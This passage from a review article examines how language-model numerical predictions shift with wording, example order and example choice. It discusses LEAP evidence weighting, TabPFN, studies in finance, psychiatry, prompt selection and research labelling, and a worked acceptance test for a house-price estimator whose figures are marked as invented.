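For a numerical target, the method starts with a prior estimate μ₀ and its standard deviation σ₀, calculated from past values where these exist. For each piece of evidence i, the model reports the value μᵢ that it implies, along with labels for the kind and strength of the evidence. A fixed table turns the labels into a standard deviation σᵢ. With τ = 1/σ² for each estimate, the forecast is the weighted average

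μ = (μ₀τ₀ + Σ μᵢτᵢ) / (τ₀ + Σ τᵢ)

Suppose the prior for a house is 340,000 with a standard deviation of 40,000. A recent valuation implies 360,000 with a standard deviation of 20,000, and an asking price implies 400,000 with a standard deviation of 40,000. The weights are 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6, and the forecast is 363,333. The order of the evidence cannot affect the forecast, because the formula is a sum and no prompt contains more than one piece of evidence. Removing a piece also shows how much it contributed. Without the asking price, the forecast is 356,000.

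The model's judgements can still vary with wording, but the formula limits how much the forecast changes. If a rewording makes the model read the valuation as 370,000 instead of 360,000, the forecast rises by two thirds of the difference, or 6,667. Labelling the valuation "weak" instead of "strong" multiplies its standard deviation by 1.20 instead of 0.85, which halves its τ and moves the forecast from 363,333 to 365,000.

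The formula assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent given the true answer. If ten articles quoted one report, the formula would count that report ten times, so the model also identifies the source of each piece and the program keeps one piece per source. In the full version, the program prompts the model for each judgement ten times and gives less weight to evidence for which the answers differ.

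Chen and colleagues compared this with a single prompt containing the same evidence. These results are for GPT-5.4-mini on 60 tasks.

| Method | Tokens per task | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 5,733 | 0.269 |
| Single prompt with the same prior, average of two answers | 11,753 | 0.250 |
| LEAP, each judgement made once | 5,869 | 0.222 |
| LEAP, repeated judgements | 11,508 | 0.206 |

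Most of the gain required almost no extra tokens, but it depended on the prior. Without one, the score was 0.281, worse than with the single prompt. On the full set of 347 tasks, the Brier score improved for three of five models and got slightly worse for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Only 52 of those tasks had numerical answers, and on these the error fell for all five models, by more than 95% for GPT-5.4-mini but by less than 1% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

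Over five runs, the overall scores of both methods typically had a standard deviation of about 0.01. The structure of the method is a better reason than these averages to expect stable forecasts.

### Letting the model write the regression

LEAP's formula is fixed in advance, but a model with access to a computer can write a program that fits a regression to the data. Once written, the program has the invariance of ordinary linear regression, and anyone can rerun it.

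The choice of program can reintroduce the instability. All the methods below ignore the order of the three sales from the opening example, but they give different prices for the 120-square-metre house.

| Method | Predicted price |
|---|---|
| Price of the sale closest in size | 310,000 |
| Straight line | 358,077 |
| Average price per square metre | 361,333 |
| Quadratic curve through all three sales | 369,714 |

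If a reworded request leads the model to fit a curve instead of a line, the prediction rises by more than 11,000. Dropping an unusual sale or taking logarithms could do the same. More data would usually narrow these gaps, since three sales provide little evidence about the shape of the relationship.

The experiments described so far did not measure how often current models switch methods in this way, because Liu and colleagues excluded generated code from the Minnesota experiment and Garnelo and Czarnecki gave Claude no tools. When a model writes code, a user can read the program and see a change of method that would be hidden if the model predicted the number directly. The user can also specify the method in the request, or save the program and apply it unchanged to every later case. A saved program makes predictions without the language model, so changes to the prompt no longer affect them.

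This approach is also more accurate when there is enough data. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the best language model scored 62.5 on row classification without any examples, while LightGBM, a standard program based on decision trees, scored 80.0 after training on all the available rows.

### Attention designed for tables

Like language models, tabular foundation models learn from examples in a single pass, but they do not process the data as text. TabPFN, the model from the Minnesota experiment, gives every cell of a table its own vector, and each layer applies attention along both rows and columns. A cell receives information from the other cells in its row, which describe the same case, so the model can relate a house's price to its area. It also receives information from its column, which holds the same variable for other cases, so the model can compare one house's area with the rest.

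TabPFN has no causal mask between the solved rows, so each can receive information from all the others. Attention computes a weighted sum, Σ wⱼvⱼ, over the cells of a column. If the weights wⱼ depend only on the contents of the cells, shuffling the rows changes the order of the terms but not the sum. A row without an answer receives information from the solved rows but sends none. The predicted price of one house therefore doesn't depend on which other houses the user asks about, whereas it can when a language model writes the predictions as a list. TabPFN also returns a distribution over possible values instead of writing digits.

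The model still has to distinguish the columns, and the information it uses to do so accounts for much of the small sensitivity to column order described earlier. Its developers trained it on artificial tables, and it does not use column names, so it has to learn from the data that a larger house usually costs more. A language model can draw on such knowledge even when there are only a few solved cases.

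That advantage disappears once a few dozen solved cases are available. Cai and colleagues estimate that to match the accuracy TabXLLM reaches with no solved cases, TabPFN v2 needs about seven per dataset for numerical targets and 34 for categories. Zhang and colleagues found that from about 64 rows onwards, TabPFN-3.5 and conventional programs trained on the same rows matched or beat every language model and decision model at classifying rows.

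## What instability means for work that needs precise and repeatable numbers

A shift in a predicted price reverses a decision only if it moves the prediction across the decision threshold. The share of decisions reversed is roughly the average shift multiplied by the density of predictions near the threshold. Suppose a lender refuses loans on houses valued below 350,000, and rewording the prompt shifts valuations by 10,000 on average. If the valuations are spread evenly between 200,000 and 600,000, about 10,000/400,000 = 2.5% of decisions change. If they are spread evenly between 330,000 and 370,000, about 25% change.

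### Financial forecasts and clinical risk scores

*FinForesight* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured such shifts in financial forecasts by GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model ran inside two research programs that let it search for evidence. The models predicted either a company's future results, such as its revenue, or the direction of a share price after some news. Rewording the question reversed the predicted direction or moved the predicted figure by more than a set tolerance in 16.8% to 23.7% of predictions, depending on the model and program.

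The average score changed by less than 0.003 on a scale that goes up to 1, which the researchers take as evidence that the models understand the task. But a stable average is of little help to an investor who buys one share based on one forecast, because that forecast may still reverse. Some reversals may reflect only small shifts, since a move from 51% to 49% changes the predicted direction. Run-to-run noise probably explains less than half of the changes. Altering only decimal places, units or nonessential values changed 7.0% to 9.2% of predictions, and that figure also includes noise.

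*Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (Panda, Bose and Joshi, 2026) tested how four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the risk that 50 invented patients would need hospital care. The study started with 15 clinically relevant facts per patient, then added up to 50 irrelevant ones, such as eye colour and a liking for chocolate, five at a time. It used four prompt styles and ran every combination five times, for 44,000 runs in all.

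As facts accumulated, GPT-4o mini's scores moved further from their starting point under all four prompt styles, while Gemini's did so clearly under only one. A prompt that required formal causal logic generally produced the largest shifts. In the explanations, one model added 0.5 to a patient's risk because the patient had a driving licence, and another answer subtracted 0.5 because the patient was bilingual.

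Panda and colleagues stress that the first five added facts caused the largest jump, but noise alone would produce a jump there. They measured the absolute difference between two averages of five runs. If single runs have a standard deviation of σ, that difference averages about 0.5σ even when the added facts have no effect. The starting point is compared with itself, so its difference is always zero. The continued rise for GPT-4o mini is better evidence that the added facts have an effect. However, some of the facts labeled "insignificant", such as exercise and relationship status, could matter to a psychiatrist.

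### Repeated runs that agree on a wrong answer

*When Stability Fails*, a March 2026 study by Nazia Riasat, used a task with known answers to test whether a model that gives the same answer each time it receives the same prompt is also reliable. Riasat gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table comparing gene activity in lung tumours and nearby lymph nodes. For each gene, the table listed the size of the difference and a p-value adjusted with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. No gene had an adjusted p-value of 0.05 or below, 35 had values between 0.05 and 0.10, and 127 had values between 0.05 and 0.15.

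The models had to list the genes within a given range or pick the 20 most promising. Riasat ran each prompt ten times at temperature 0 and compared the lists using the Jaccard index, which is the number of genes in both lists divided by the number in either. The index is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with no genes in common.

| Comparison | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
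| Genes at 0.05 or below, against the correct list | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Genes from 0.05 to 0.10, against the correct list | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Top 20, against a ranking by p-value | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Top 20, between repeated runs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Top 20, between two wordings | 0.74 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

The errors in the first two rows are the clearest, because anyone can check them by reading one column of the table. The correct answer to the first task was an empty list, but Claude returned genes. For the second task, we can estimate the other two models' lists from another overlap measure in the paper. Gemini's figures fit a list of 123 to 127 genes that included all 35 correct ones, as if it had used an upper limit of 0.15 instead of 0.10. GPT-5.2's figures fit a list of 46 genes, 26 of them correct. These answers were wrong even though repeated runs typically gave identical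 lists.

The top-20 results are weaker evidence against the models. Riasat's reference ranked genes by p-value alone, but the models were instructed to consider the size of the difference as well. GPT-5.2 shared only 5 of its 20 genes with the reference, but it may have been following that instruction. Gemini's list matched the reference perfectly, which suggests that it used only the p-values.

The second prompt also changed the task. The first asked for a balance of size and p-value, while the second asked the model to rank mainly by size and use p-values only to break ties, so a good analyst would change the list. Gemini kept 3 of its 20 genes and GPT-5.2 kept 17, but without a reference for each instruction we cannot tell which response was better. Claude's lists were identical, but this is little reassurance because in a separate ranking task, none of the 20 identifiers it returned in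 each run were in the table. A program could have filtered the column without error. A fault in supplying the data might explain such a complete failure, and Riasat tested only one dataset.

### Choosing the best prompt

Teams often test several prompts on a sample of questions and use the one that scores best. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, checked whether the same prompt would score best on a different sample. They tested 20 prompts with three small open-weight models on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and general-knowledge questions (MMLU). For each sample size, they drew five random samples. The table shows how many different prompts came first across the five samples, and the average correlation between the full rankings.

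| Model and test | Winners, 50 questions | Winners, 100 | Winners, 200 | Rank correlation, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.88 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Phi-3-mini, GSM8K | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.91 |
| Phi-3-mini, MMLU | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.86 |

Even with 200 questions per sample, two samples agreed on the best prompt only 18% of the time on average. The overall rankings were much steadier because the bad prompts reliably ranked low, but the good prompts scored too close together to separate. If two prompts give different results on 20% of questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about √(0.2/N), where N is the number of questions. That is 3.2 percentage points for 200 questions, and detecting a true difference of one point would take about 8,000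 questions.

Du and colleagues propose choosing the prompt with the highest lower confidence bound,

average score − z × s/√K

where s is the standard deviation of the prompt's scores over K samples and z sets the size of the penalty. Suppose prompt A scores 60, 70, 70 and 80 on four samples and prompt B scores 68, 69, 69 and 70. A has the higher average, 70 against 69. With z = 1, A's bound is 70 − 8.2/2 = 65.9 and B's is 69 − 0.8/2 = 68.6, so the rule picks B.

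The evidence for the rule is weak. The researchers used four of five samples to choose a prompt and the fifth to test it. The rule did better than choosing the prompt with the highest average score in 6 of 18 settings, worse in 4 and the same in 8. Its largest gain, from 22.8% to 31.2% for Qwen on mathematics, comes from five tests whose scores varied by about 13 points. The rule also penalises a prompt when one sample happens to contain harder questions, even though those questions lower every prompt's score. Comparing prompts question by question removes that shared variation. If several prompts remain indistinguishable, a user who needs a stable number can choose the prompt whose individual predictions vary least, or average the predictions from those prompts.

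### Scores that survived a change of prompt

Some numerical judgements are much steadier. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, used GPT-4o to score people's written reasons for 55,463 forecasts. The model rated each text from 0 to 2 on 60 patterns, such as overconfidence or the use of statistics. The researchers then shuffled the patterns, replaced digits with words, and removed parts of the requested output. Between 82.0% and 95.3% of GPT-4o's scores stayed the same, as did 86.0% to 92.8% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. The top figure for each model comes from a version with only two possible scores.

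Even careless scorers would agree often, because most scores are zero. A typical text showed about 11 of the 60 patterns, or 18%. Two scorers who each marked a random 18% of patterns as present would agree on 71% of the patterns.

Asking about each pattern in a separate request had a far larger effect, which a test limited to small edits would have missed. Only 59.6% of GPT-4o's scores and 75.0% of Gemini's matched the originals. GPT-4o gave 497 of 500 texts the top score for a mismatch between the forecast and its reasons, although in the main analysis nearly every text showed a match. Seeing the other patterns in the list had apparently helped the model interpret each one.

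The remaining instability did little harm for this study's purpose. The researchers combined the 60 scores and compared the result with forecasting accuracy over thousands of texts. The correlation with the accuracy of single forecasts was 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores and 0.19 for GPT-4o's. The correlation with forecasters' accuracy over a season was 0.54 for Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores and 0.51 for GPT-4o's.

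*Interpreting the Interpreter* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to estimate market volatility after the European Central Bank's press conferences, and its result was also reassuring. Across 15 variations of the prompt, the estimates appeared to differ more between conferences than between prompts. *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026) requested attractiveness scores for 30 stocks about 350 times each and found negligible noise. The scores were repeatable, but the study didn't vary the wording, which could still shift them substantially.

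### Research conclusions that reverse

Researchers increasingly use language models to label texts and then run statistics on the labels. A few errors can reverse the result if they affect one group of texts more than another. Suppose 30% of one party's speeches and 26% of another's concern the economy. If a model labels the first party's speeches perfectly but wrongly labels 10% of the second party's other speeches as economic, the second share becomes 26% + 0.10 × 74% = 33.4%. The second party then appears to discuss the economy more than the first, even though the model labelled 92.6% of its speeches correctly.

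Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often a study's conclusion changes when language models replace human labellers. They used 18 models, each with five to seven prompts per task, to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science. They tested 2,361 hypotheses with both the models' labels and human ones. The error rate is the average of two rates: how often the models' labels produced a significant effect where the human labels showed none, and how often they missed or reversed an effect that the human labels showed. It was about 31% for the best models, including GPT-4o, and 50% for the smallest. Random labels would have given about 53%.

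Someone who wanted a particular result could usually get it by trying different models and prompts. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false effect, and for 68.3% of the true effects, at least one combination reversed the direction. These figures are high partly because there were so many attempts, since 90 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false effect 99% of the time. The rate for a single combination is more informative, and for GPT-4o it was 26%.

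Errors were most common when the p-value was close to 0.05, but they also occurred far from it. Baumann and colleagues advise researchers to commit to their models and prompts in advance and report the results from all of them. They also found that using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10% but led to more missed true effects.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, dispute the assumption that the human label is right. They repeated labelling tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apart from one older model, the models agreed with three trained human coders about as often as the coders agreed with one another. Disagreements clustered on the same ambiguous texts, and clearer instructions reduced them. If these results hold, replacing one careful human coder with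 another could also change a borderline finding. The three coders were the paper's authors, so an independent replication would be useful.

Ambiguity cannot explain all the errors that Baumann and colleagues found, because they removed texts on which human annotators disagreed. However, they used older models, and nobody has repeated their test of conclusions with the newer ones. High agreement on labels does not guarantee correct conclusions either, as the example of the two parties shows.

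Results can also vary when a model writes the analysis instead of predicting the numbers directly. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, researchers ran the same request on the same data ten times per set-up. The code was almost always valid, but the way it handled missing values and selected records varied between runs, and the estimated slopes differed in size and even in sign. Most set-ups showed no significant relationship, so a change of sign often meant little. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) reports that AI analysts with different models and assigned perspectives reached different but defensible conclusions.

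### An acceptance test for a price estimator

A company that wants to price houses with a language model can test the model's stability first. In *On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal*, Geerts, Reusens and colleagues (2025) measured how accurately three models from 2024, including GPT-4o-mini, priced houses in four markets. Ten example sales generally worked better than three, especially when they mixed nearby houses with similar ones. A standard program based on decision trees was still more accurate. When asked for price ranges that would contain the true price 90% of the time, the models gave ranges that were too narrow, so a model's stated range is not a reliable measure of its stability.

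The test could proceed as follows. All the figures from here to the end of the section are invented.

1. Set the tolerance before collecting any results. At most 5% of predictions may lie more than 10,000 from the average prediction for the same house.
2. Fix the exact model version, the provider, the settings, the output format and the rule for extracting the price.
3. Choose 100 houses that sold after the model's training data ended, including some near any threshold that affects a decision.
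4. For each house, send one prompt 20 times unchanged. Then try 20 wordings, 20 orders of the examples and 20 sets of 50 example sales, varying one feature at a time.
5. Send 20 more prompts per house, each with a wording, order and example set drawn at random.
6. Fit a linear regression to each of the same example sets and use it to price the same houses.

This takes 100 requests per house, or 10,000 in total. The fourth step subtracts the variance of the unchanged prompt from that of the others to identify the sources of the spread. The fifth measures the spread users would face, including any interaction between the features.

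| Measure | Language model | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation from repeating the prompt | 2,000 | 0 |
| From the order of examples | 3,000 | 0 |
| From the wording | 4,000 | 0 |
| From the choice of examples | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| From all of these together | 8,100 | 5,000 |
| Share of predictions outside the tolerance | 21% | 4.6% |
| Mean absolute error against the sale price | 24,000 | 26,000 |

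The language model is slightly more accurate but fails the test, while the regression just passes. The regression's predictions should also vary with the choice of examples, and they do, because different sales provide different information. Their spread therefore shows how much of the language model's spread any method would have. The calculation of the shares assumes that predictions follow a normal distribution with the same spread for every house.

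Averaging predictions over nine example orders would barely help, because wording and the choice of examples cause most of the spread. The standard deviation would fall only to 7,300, with 17% of predictions still outside the tolerance. Averaging nine requests that differ in wording, choice of examples and order would reduce it to 2,700 and bring almost every prediction within the tolerance, but the mean absolute error would fall only to about 23,200.

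The company could instead fix one wording and one set of examples. This would reduce the standard deviation to 3,600, and under 1% of predictions would fall outside the tolerance. But, like sorting the data, it would hide the effects of that wording and those examples without removing them. The company should at least check the error under several wordings before choosing one.

Four wordings are too few to estimate reliably how much predictions vary with wording. If each wording shifts all predicted prices by its own fixed amount, a standard deviation of 4,000 measured from four wordings is compatible with a true value from about 2,300 to 14,900. With 20 wordings, the range is 3,000 to 5,800. Testing more houses would not narrow either range.

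The company should also report the spread for each house. Half the houses might have a standard deviation of 4,000 and the other half 10,700, which gives the same overall figure of 8,100. About 1% of predictions would then fall outside the tolerance in the first group and 35% in the second. Staff could value the second group by hand if they can identify it in advance, for instance because the houses are unusual. The company needs to repeat the test for each new model version.

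### Which uses tolerate the spread

An estimator with a standard deviation of 8,100 is good enough for a buyer deciding which houses to visit, or for an agent who wants a first figure to check against recent sales, because a person reviews the result. It can also flag listings whose asking price is 100,000 too high, because that gap is far larger than the standard deviation.

Averaging over many houses reduces independent deviations but not a deviation shared by every valuation. If the deviations are independent, the average of 1,000 valuations has a standard deviation of only about 260. If a prompt wording raises every valuation by 4,000, the average is also 4,000 too high, however many houses it covers.

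The same estimator is unsuitable for automatic loan decisions at a fixed limit, unless a person reviews every case near the limit. It is also a poor way to track one house's value over time, because the difference between two valuations made with different prompts has a standard deviation of 8,100 × √2, or about 11,400. An apparent rise of 10,000 could easily come from the change of prompt. An auditor who must reproduce a figure exactly needs the stored answer or a saved program, since a new request may return a different price.
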